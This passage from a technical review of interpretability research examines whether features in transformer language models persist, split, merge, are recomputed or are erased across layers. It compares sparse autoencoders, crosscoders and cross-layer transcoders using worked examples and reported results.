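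These examples of specialisation have the same ambiguity as the "spring" example. The general "evidence" feature may have split, or it may persist alongside a new feature for courts. Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialisation happens, and suggest comparing the decoder weights of the general and specific latents to find what was added.

They also suggest that splitting and merging explain why some latents vanish without a trace in the next SAE's reconstruction error. Their selection rule makes splitting unlikely. A latent counted as vanished if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. After a clean split, each narrower latent would be active only where the broad one had been, so the broad latent's necessity for it would be close to 1. A merge is still possible, since a latent that accounts for less than 40% of a broader latent's tokens passes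 the filter. The error check could also miss a feature that the next layer had moved to a new direction, because it tests only the old direction.

### Splitting without any change in the model

A feature can also split between a smaller and a larger SAE trained on the same layer. Bricken and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2023. Their smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The model was the same, so the split came entirely from the SAEs.

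This kind of splitting is common. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders, which are networks similar to SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57.0% of latents matched more than one latent in a transcoder with about 32,000 per layer, counting a decoder cosine above 0.5 as a match. Only 2.7% of components found by decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations had more than one match. However, these components had low similarity between runs in general, so many may have had no match.

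A similar problem appears in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model much larger than GPT-2. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them, but found none. The latents also became less general as the dictionary got larger.

*C²R* (2026) points out that the usual training objectives do nothing to prevent splitting. Suppose one latent has an activation of 1 on 25 tokens, and another dictionary divides these tokens between two latents, 9 to one and 16 to the other. Either way, the activations add up to 25 and one latent is active per token, so neither a penalty on total activation nor TopK favours either dictionary. *C²R* adds a penalty on the length of each latent's vector of activations across many samples. This penalty is √25 = 5 for the single latent and √9 + √16 = 7 for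 the pair, so it favours the unsplit feature.

A general latent can also survive but fail to activate on some inputs that contain its feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with four artificial features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One was active on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then let the second feature occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The first latent no longer activated when the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. Training for sparsity rewards it because one active latent can then represent both features.

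Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. In layer 3, one latent responds to most tokens that start with "S" but not to "short", which activates a separate latent. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

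Absorption and splitting were both more frequent in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more frequent in larger ones. This affects comparisons between layers, because the public SAEs for Gemma differ in sparsity. The layer 3 SAE in this example has 59 active latents per token, while its neighbours in the set that Balagansky and colleagues matched have 141 and 125. The "starts with S" feature could therefore seem to lose words to narrower latents in layer 3 and regain them in layer 4, even if the model represented it the same way throughout.

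A change in dictionary size can be equally misleading. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a model with features for "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every cat and every dog is also a pet. A dictionary with one latent uses it as a general latent, active on both animals. With two latents, the dictionary has one for pet cats and one for pet dogs, but none that covers both. With three, it has one each for "pet", "cat" and "dog", so the general latent returns. If these dictionaries came from three successive layers, the general feature would appear to split and then re-form.

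Merges and gates can also come from the dictionary. An SAE with too few latents may combine correlated features into one, which the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls hedging. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how larger dictionaries can create apparent AND gates. Suppose a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one may instead have nine latents, one for each combination, because it can then represent "blue square" with one active latent instead of two. The "blue square" latent has a necessity of 1 with both "blue" and "square", just like an AND gate between layers. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in the smaller ones.

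The GPT-2 SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used are all the same size, so a difference in size can't explain their gates and specialised latents, but differences in random seed and sparsity could. An SAE of fixed size also has more latents per feature in a layer that holds fewer features, so it may divide those features more finely.

### Separating the dictionary from the model

One control is to count splits between two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds. If 10% of latents split between seeds in layer 5 and 12% split between layers 5 and 6, the model accounts for little of the splitting between layers. The SAEs would need the same size, sparsity and amount of training. Suvorikova and colleagues have a measure that could be used for both comparisons, since one version uses only activations and doesn't require the two SAEs to share a space. In their idealised model of absorption,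 a general latent that has lost 20% of its mean squared activation to a specific latent sends 80% of its mass to its counterpart and 20% to the specific latent. The same calculation could show whether a general latent loses more between layers than between seeds.

A second control is to look for the narrower features in the earlier layer. In the "spring" example, if layer 6 creates the distinction between the season and the coil, even a larger SAE for layer 5 should have no separate latents for them. If it does, the distinction was there before the apparent split. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the stream) can test this without an SAE, by checking whether the two meanings can already be told apart in layer 5.

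Neither Suvorikova and colleagues nor Leask and colleagues compared different layers, and none of the cross-layer studies discussed here combines such a baseline with a count of splits or merges between layers. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) has the same gap, though it follows how features are born and differentiate during training rather than across layers. It trains a new SAE for every checkpoint and layer, each for only 4,000 steps, so some of these events may reflect differences between SAEs.

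Chanin and colleagues' absorption measure can't fill this gap in later layers because it relies on ablating the token that carries the spelling information. After layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has already moved that information to the end of the prompt. In the layers where the measure works, they saw no obvious trend in absorption with depth.

### Amplified or computed again?

Laptev and colleagues class a latent as processed when it has close matches in both the previous stream and the MLP's output. The match in the MLP's output shows that the MLP has written the feature's direction again. This could be amplification, where the MLP reads the feature and adds more of it, or re-derivation, where the MLP computes the feature from other information.

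For example, suppose a latent for French text has an activation of 4 after layer 5, and the stream also contains a latent for accented letters. The table shows what happens to the French latent in layer 6, with and without ablation in layer 5.

| Case | What the MLP in layer 6 adds | Activation after layer 6 | Activation after ablation in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing | 4 | 0 |
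| Amplification | 4, based on the "French" latent | 8 | 0 |
| Re-derivation | 4, based on the accents | 8 | 4 |

Without the ablation, amplification and re-derivation look identical. Removing what the MLP writes instead wouldn't distinguish them, because the activation would be 4 in both cases. The ablation in layer 5 also has to cover every token of the passage, because attention could otherwise copy the feature back from a neighbouring token. A component might also write the feature only when it is missing, as some attention heads do in what researchers call self-repair. The activation would then be 4 with or without the ablation.

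The available evidence points more towards amplification than re-derivation, since the sublayers in Laptev and colleagues' ablations had apparently been reading the removed latent. Re-derivation might explain the cases in which the sublayer's latent stayed active.

Lindsey and colleagues' dictionary for the stream before an MLP and the MLP's output also shows MLPs writing existing features again. Its latents fall into three clear groups: those found only in the stream before the MLP, only in the MLP's output, or in both. For latents found in both, the two directions were only weakly similar on average, and the similarity varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that MLPs pass many features on along a different axis. For example, if the stream contains (4, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 3), the sum is (4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the old direction. Repeated writes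 of this kind may explain why features drift as they move through the layers. But this dictionary can't reveal re-derivation, because it computes each latent's activation from the stream before the MLP and uses that same activation for both places.

Ameisen and colleagues give the clearest example of repeated amplification. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder and graphed the direct effects between latents on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph contained a path of length seven made entirely of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The Copenhagen latents also activated a latent for Denmark, which started a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other.

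When Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to all later MLP outputs, the seven steps collapsed into latents in layer 1. Paths through the graph also averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the model computes the feature only once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of logical operations that such transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-layer graph misrepresents the model if the model does contain the Copenhagen–Denmark chain.

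Kendiukhov suggests that Geneformer rebuilds its biological features at every layer, which would be re-derivation on a much larger scale. The evidence is low match rates between layers, which don't distinguish rebuilding from other kinds of change. A feature rebuilt in its old direction would have a match in the previous layer, and one rebuilt in a new direction would look like any other new feature. Only ablating the old version could show whether the layer depends on it to compute the new one.

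With one family of SAEs, Cho and colleagues found that an ablated word nearly always regained its rank. This is also only indirect evidence that the model computes features again. The model may have computed the word again, or the ablated latent may have held only a small part of it.

The Copenhagen–Denmark chain would be a good test case for re-derivation. If the chain exists in the model, removing Copenhagen from the stream at the start should prevent both sets of latents from activating. Removing it after the Denmark latent activates should have a smaller effect, because later MLPs could use Denmark to write Copenhagen again.

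## Can one dictionary describe features at every layer?

Matching methods such as SAE Match compare dictionaries from separate training runs, so differences between runs can look like changes in the model. Training one dictionary on many layers at once removes the need for matching, because each latent keeps its identity from layer to layer. But each design relies on an assumption about what stays the same in a feature across layers, such as its direction or the tokens that activate it, and this assumption affects how long features seem to last.

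### One direction for all layers

The simplest design is an ordinary SAE that learns from every layer's residual stream. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treat the vectors from different layers as separate training examples, so each token in a 12-layer model provides 12 examples. All layers share one encoder and one decoder, which means that a feature has to keep its direction to keep its latent. The main term of the loss is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the input:

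$$\frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

Without the division, training would favour the later layers, where the residual stream vectors have the largest norms. In the main experiments, a TopK function keeps 32 latents active for each token at each layer.

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To check this, they turned each latent's activations into a distribution over layers. If latent j has activation z_j(t, ℓ) on token t after layer ℓ, the share of layer ℓ is

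$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(t, \ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(t, \ell')}$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. Here is an example with invented activations for one latent in a six-layer model:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
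| Token B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Both tokens together | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Across the two tokens, the latent is active at four of the six layers, but on each token it is active at only two. Its variance on a single token is 10% of its variance over both tokens.

Real latents show the same pattern. Lawson and colleagues found that, over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a single latent was 54–88% of the variance for all latents combined, so a typical latent was active at many layers. But on a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the latent's own total. As a rough illustration, suppose a 12-layer model has activity spread evenly over its layers, and the first figure is 70%. The variance on a single token would then equal that of activity spread evenly over about 1.4 to 3.3 consecutive layers. This is fewer than the roughly five layers that Balagansky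 and colleagues estimated for Gemma 2 2B from separate SAEs.

A feature can persist after its latent switches off, because a shared decoder gives each latent the same direction at every layer, while the feature's direction may change. If a feature's direction turned by 25° in every layer, its cosine similarity with the original direction would be 0.91 after one layer, 0.64 after two and 0.26 after three. The SAE would need several latents to cover it, each active for a layer or two. A latent also switches off when 32 others have higher activations, even if its feature is still present.

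Lawson and colleagues used a tuned lens to test the effect of feature directions changing between layers. The lens has a learned map for each layer that approximately converts that layer's stream into the last layer's form. They applied the maps before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder. The variance on a single token rose relative to the latent's total, but that total fell to 37–41% of the overall variance, which accounts for at least part of the rise. Their plots show only a modest increase in the number of layers a latent covers. The test doesn't rule out drift, because the maps were trained to predict the model's output, not to line up individual features.

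Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also use one encoder and one decoder, but they encode only one layer per token. Their system, RouteSAE, adds up the stream vectors from the middle half of the model and uses a small learned matrix to turn the sum into a probability for each layer. The SAE receives the vector from the most probable layer i, multiplied by that probability, and learns to reconstruct it:

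$$x = p_i\, h^{(i)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$$

This design assumes that each token has one layer where its features are easiest to find. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 64 active latents, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs. A version that chose layers at random sometimes found even more, but its count fell faster as the number of active latents increased. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on different layers rather than from the router's choices.

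RouteSAE can't measure whether a feature persists across layers, because it never encodes the same token at two layers. The layer the router selects is also poor evidence of where a feature is strongest. The loss rewards only low reconstruction error, so the router may select layers that are easy to reconstruct.

### Crosscoders: one activation, many directions

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues allows directions to change, since each latent has its own decoder vector at every layer. The latent's single activation is the sum of what the encoders read from all layers:

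$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} z + b_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}$$

With d_i^(ℓ) for the decoder vector of latent i at layer ℓ, and λ for the strength of the sparsity penalty, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert h^{(\ell)} - \hat h^{(\ell)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{(\ell)} \rVert$$

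We can read a latent's lifespan from the lengths of its decoder vectors across the layers. A latent with long vectors at layers 6 to 9 and very short ones elsewhere seems to represent a feature that lasts four layers. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents peak at one layer and weaken on both sides. Sometimes the drop is sudden, but it is often gradual, and many latents have substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers.

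They also tried limiting each latent to a window of K neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly evenly as K grew from one layer to all 18, so there was no sign that features have a typical lifespan. If most features lasted about five layers, for example, we would expect windows much wider than five to bring little further benefit.

However, the profile is the same for every token. If a latent's decoder vector is twice as long at layer 5 as at layer 10, the latent contributes twice as much at layer 5 on every token where it is active. The multi-layer SAE's latents, by contrast, were active at different layers on different tokens. If a feature appears at layer 5 in some contexts and layer 10 in others, a crosscoder would have to represent it with several latents, or with one latent that has an average profile. Lawson and colleagues started with a similar design but abandoned it because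 a single set of activations for all layers makes it hard to see how information flows between layers.

A feature's decoder vectors may also get shorter across layers because the residual stream grows. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training, so a contribution that stays the same size while the stream grows will have a shorter decoder vector at each successive layer.

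In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents depend on all the layers in their profiles. They trained crosscoders on eight layers from the middle of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they divided the sum of its eight decoder lengths by the largest of them. This ratio is 1 for a latent confined to one layer and 8 for a latent spread evenly across all eight. They then zeroed the input from one layer at a time, measured the relative change in the latent's activation, and calculated the same ratio for these changes. The ratio averaged above 7 for decoder lengths but only about 2 for changes in activation.

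Demou and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn features that span layers, which seems too strong. If a feature is present at all eight layers, the encoder needs to read it from only one, since the other seven carry the same information. The gap does show that a profile is weaker evidence than it appears, because the decoder can learn a vector at any layer whose contents correlate with the latent, even if the encoder gets nothing from that layer. A latent whose encoder detects "animal" at layer 10 could have a decoder vector at layer 2 that represents the word "cat", and its profile would then combine two different features.

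Their remedy combines two changes. The first makes the weights for all layers depend on a smaller set of shared factors. The second replaces each layer's input with zeros 5% of the time during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. Together, they roughly doubled the average number of layers on which a latent depends. But the second change penalises any latent that relies on a single layer, so the greater spread is partly a result of the training objective. For Gemma, adding the second change to the first also lowered the average score on six classification tasks from 81.9 to 73.0, though both scores were above the ordinary crosscoder's 51.2.

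### Cross-layer transcoders: repeated writes

In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, each latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If y^(ℓ) is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ, the prediction is

$$z^{(\ell)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad \hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to \ell)} z^{(k)}$$

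and training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{(\ell)} - y^{(\ell)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \lVert d_i^{(\ell)} \rVert\, z_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here d_i^(ℓ) is all the decoder vectors of latent i joined end to end, and c is a constant.

When a latent contributes to many layers, it means something different in a cross-layer transcoder than in a crosscoder. A feature that stays unchanged in the residual stream needs a decoder vector only for the MLP that wrote it. A latent that contributes to ten MLP outputs represents ten separate writes, all predicted from one layer. The design assumes that these writes repeat a single computation. Ameisen and colleagues found that some latents contribute mainly to one or a few layers, others contribute all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

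With these latents in place of the MLPs, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ablation gave some support for the links between latents, since the influence of one latent on another calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent. But neither result shows that later MLPs repeat an earlier computation, because a later MLP may depend on an intermediate result that the transcoder skips.

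*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. After training on all 16 possible inputs, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table for the final answer. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs, but kept the second layer's step.

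Real models show signs of the same shift towards early layers. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction, whereas with separate transcoders the contribution was spread roughly evenly across layers. The models' true computation is unknown, so the cross-layer transcoder may be right and the separate ones may show steps that the models don't perform.

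### How sparsity penalties affect lifespans

The sparsity penalty helps determine whether a joint dictionary represents a feature that persists across layers with one latent or several. Suppose a feature contributes equally to nine layers, with activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 at each. The dictionary could represent it with a single latent for all nine layers or a separate latent for each.

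| Penalty | One latent for nine layers | Nine latents for one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the decoder lengths (crosscoder) | 9 | 9 |
| Length of the joined decoder vector (cross-layer transcoder, before tanh) | √9 = 3 | 9 |
| Number of active latents (TopK) | 1 | 9 |

The crosscoder's penalty is the same whether one latent covers nine layers or nine latents cover one layer each, although a limited dictionary still favours the single latent because it leaves eight others free. The other two penalties strongly favour the single latent. The tanh strengthens this preference because it never exceeds 1, so extending a very active latent to another layer adds almost nothing to the penalty. The same feature could therefore appear to last nine layers with one penalty and one layer with another.

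The obvious fix for the cross-layer transcoder is to use the sum of the decoder norms in its penalty, as the crosscoder does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes this but doesn't test it. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers, so the penalty may not be the main cause of the shift.

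Adding up the lengths creates a different artefact. Take a latent with activation 1 that should contribute c at some layer. If its decoder vector there has length w, the part of the loss that depends on w is

$$(c - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

The minimum is at w = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that contributes 0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at five successive layers gets decoder lengths of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, so its profile covers only three of the five layers where it is present.

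This problem first drew attention in crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. When training penalized decoder length, some latents looked exclusive to the chat model even though the base model had the same feature. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents and does not penalize decoder length, largely avoided this.

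The choice of penalty may also help explain why the crosscoder profiles above differ so much. Lindsey and colleagues penalised decoder lengths and found profiles with a peak, while Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK and found nearly flat ones. The flat profiles cover only eight middle layers, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, we should expect penalising decoder lengths to make lifespans look too short. BatchTopK could make them look too long, because it doesn't stop a latent from having decoder vectors at layers where it is only weakly correlated with the contents.

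Latents that seem exclusive to one layer may be unreliable for another reason. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that latents exclusive to one of two models tend to activate unusually often and respond to several unrelated things. If this also holds across layers, the latents that seem to span the fewest layers would be the hardest to interpret.

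### Removing what carries over

A joint dictionary uses one latent for a feature that persists across layers. *ReSAE* instead trains each SAE only on the part of a layer's activations that a linear map can't predict from the previous selected layer. It reconstructs the residual stream by adding the SAE's output to the linear map's prediction from the previous selected layer's reconstruction.

The experiments used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B and every fourth, sixth or eighth layer of part of Gemma 2 9B. In Pythia, the new SAEs explained less of the variance in the residual stream than ordinary SAEs did (78.0–86.4%, against 82.3–90.2%), but they preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the original activations. With 320 active latents and all four layers replaced, the prediction loss was 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260. The new SAEs' decoder directions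 also overlapped less than those of ordinary SAEs. These results suggest that ordinary SAEs use part of their dictionaries to represent information carried over from earlier layers that contributes little to the predictions.

Ordinary SAEs did better than this method in two cases. They preserved Pythia's predictions better at the lowest numbers of active latents when each SAE received activations that earlier replacements had already changed. They were also usually better at removing a misleading cue, such as gender in a test of recognising professions, without damaging the useful signal. Removing the predictable part can apparently take away information that matters for such interventions. None of these tests measures whether the removed part consists of features that persisted.

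### Training one layer to predict the next

Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train neighbouring dictionaries to correspond. In their sparse-to-sparse method, the active latents z at layer t predict the stream at the next layer. The next layer's encoder then turns this prediction into latents, which training compares with the latents for the real stream:

$$\hat h^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}, \qquad \hat z^{(t+1)} = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} \hat h^{(t+1)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big)$$

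$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat z^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$$

In the first of two training phases, each dictionary learns to predict the next layer's stream with 64 active latents. The second phase uses the loss above with 32 active latents and works backwards from the last layer, whose dictionary learns to preserve the model's output. The method assumes that a small set of latents in one layer largely determines the set in the next. A feature can change direction, split or merge, as long as the change is predictable.

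The table compares it with other methods on GPT-2 Large. The top-5 share is the fraction of a latent's total connection strength, measured from the weights, that goes to its five strongest partners in the next layer. R² measures how well the latents' pre-TopK inputs in one layer linearly predict those in the next. Output KL is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original predictions and those after one layer's stream is replaced by its reconstruction. Causal importance is the further increase in KL when the most active latents are ablated. The last two columns show how far steering changed the sentiment of generated text and the accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

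| Method | Top-5 share | R² | Output KL | Causal importance | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAEs | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| One shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.079 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.391 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| SAEs trained to preserve the output | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.049 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.432 |
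| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.197 | 0.498 |

The shared encoder, which uses the same directions at every layer but has separate decoders, came last on every measure. This is further evidence that fixed directions don't suit all layers. However, Lawson and colleagues found that their fully shared SAE reconstructed the residual stream about as well as single-layer SAEs did.

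Kaneko and colleagues warn that the first two columns partly reflect the training objective, since a method that trains latents to predict their successors should score well on how predictable those successors are. When they repeated the second phase on GPT-2 Large with the dense stream as the target instead of latents, the top-5 share fell from 0.545 to 0.314. The language model was the same in both cases, so the stronger correspondence with latents as the target comes from how the dictionaries divide up its activations.

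Two more controls, averaged over eight models with up to 2 billion parameters or so, show how misleading a single score can be.

| Prediction of the next layer | Top-5 share | R² | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current stream, unchanged | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| A direct map from latents to latents | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

Predicting the next layer by copying the residual stream gives an R² of 0.323, so part of any correspondence score reflects how little the stream changes in one layer. The direct map has the most concentrated connections, but its latents predict the next layer no better than copying does.

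Kaneko and colleagues therefore rely mainly on ablation and steering, which the training objective doesn't optimise directly. Causal importance averaged 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse learning over the eight models, against 0.185 for SAEs trained to preserve the output. When steering strengths were set so that each method changed the output distribution equally, sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large for such small models, since 0.498 corresponds to about 81 of the 163 test questions. These results show that the latents can be used to change the model's behaviour, but not that linked latents represent the same feature.

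A small test comparing the meanings of linked latents supports the links more directly. One language model described 50 latents from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and their strongest partners in the next layer, and another classified whether each pair referred to the same concept. It classified 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs as matching, compared with 48% of the pairs from SAEs trained to preserve the output and 2% of random pairs.

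Longer chains show several changes also suggested by separate SAEs. A latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, while a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Over 20 chains, the share of connection strength that went to the strongest partner fell from 0.28 to 0.24 in four steps. For SAEs trained to preserve the output, it fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The sparse-to-sparse links are stronger, but they weaken at about the same relative rate.

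## How do later layers erase what earlier layers wrote?

What a layer writes to the residual stream stays there until a later layer adds something close to its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some attention heads and MLPs do this to free up space, which they called memory management. They argued that a transformer has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 MLPs, and they all read from and write to a stream of only 768 dimensions. If information is useful for only a few layers, removing it afterwards would keep it from interfering with what later layers write.

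Some theoretical models need to erase what earlier layers wrote. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Values left over from one pass could interfere with the next, so its constructions reset them to zero. The paper shows how layers can write, read and delete numbers in the residual stream. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

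### Measuring what is left of a write

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, describe erasure as a sequence of three steps. One component writes to the stream, later components use the write, and then an erasing component reads it and adds a negative version. To measure how much of a write b is present in a vector a, they use the projection ratio:

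$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If a is the stream at a later point, a ratio of 1 means the write is still there in full, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. If a is another component's output, the size of a negative ratio is the share of the write that component cancels.

Suppose a head writes b = (4, 0), so that ‖b‖² = 16, and a later component writes (−3.6, 1).

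| Point in the model | Stream | Projection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the head writes | (0, 3) | 0/16 = 0 |
| After the head writes | (4, 3) | 16/16 = 1 |
| After the later component writes | (0.4, 4) | 1.6/16 = 0.1 |

The later component's ratio is −14.4/16 = −0.9, so it cancels 90% of the head's write. But the ratio doesn't show why. The component may write (−3.6, 1) at every comma, whatever the head wrote, in which case the cancellation is a coincidence. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also exclude cases where a third component causes both writes. To show that the later component erases the head's write, we have to hide that write from it and check whether its negative write disappears.

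The ratio also does not account for the length of the residual stream vector. If later layers add larger writes without cancelling any of an earlier one, the earlier write's ratio stays at 1, even though it makes up a smaller share of the stream.

### Six heads that erase another head's output

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. They ran 300 samples from the training data through the model and measured how much of each component's output remained at each later point.

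The most striking case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). Its ratio rises to about 1 after the head writes and stays there until the end of layer 1. The attention sublayer of layer 2 then lowers it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that sublayer consistently remove part of L0H2's output. The median ratio of their combined output is −0.907, so together they typically remove about 91% of it.

To test for causation, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output only from the input to the six heads' values. A head's values determine what it copies from the tokens it attends to, while its queries and keys determine which tokens those are. With this path blocked, the ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12, and the heads' own ratios were close to zero, so the heads respond to what L0H2 wrote. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, which suggests that later components also take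 part in the erasure.

This is strong evidence that erasure happens, but it comes from one head in one small model. It is weaker evidence for memory management, because Janiak and colleagues didn't test whether any component uses L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it. If none does, the six heads may be correcting an unhelpful write rather than removing information that is no longer needed.

### Misleading credit for predictions

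Erasure causes problems for direct logit attribution (DLA), a common method for finding which components are responsible for a prediction. DLA applies the logit lens to a single component's write and ignores how later layers respond to it. If a head adds 2 to a token's logit and later heads respond by removing 1.8, DLA assigns +2 to the first head and −1.8 to the others, even though the first head's write raised the logit by only 0.2 overall.

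Janiak and colleagues measured this on 30 samples of text. At every position, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the difference between their logits. They did the same for the part of the six erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. The slope of the best-fitting line was −0.613, so on average these heads removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

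They also constructed four prompts on which DLA gives L0H2 undeserved credit. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and according to DLA, L0H2 contributes to this preference. But L0H2's contribution hardly changed in 300 trials where its input was replaced with unrelated text. The same replacement strongly affected the heads with the highest DLA scores on the four prompts.

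The cupboard test alone shows only that L0H2 doesn't use the prompt. A head could favour "bottom" on every input and still affect the output. The negative correlation suggests that much of L0H2's contribution never reaches the output. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a component on prompts with different correct answers and checking DLA results by changing the component's input or output. The same caution applies to using the logit lens on an SAE latent's decoder direction, since later layers may cancel part of it too.

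### Erasing without knowing the length of the stream

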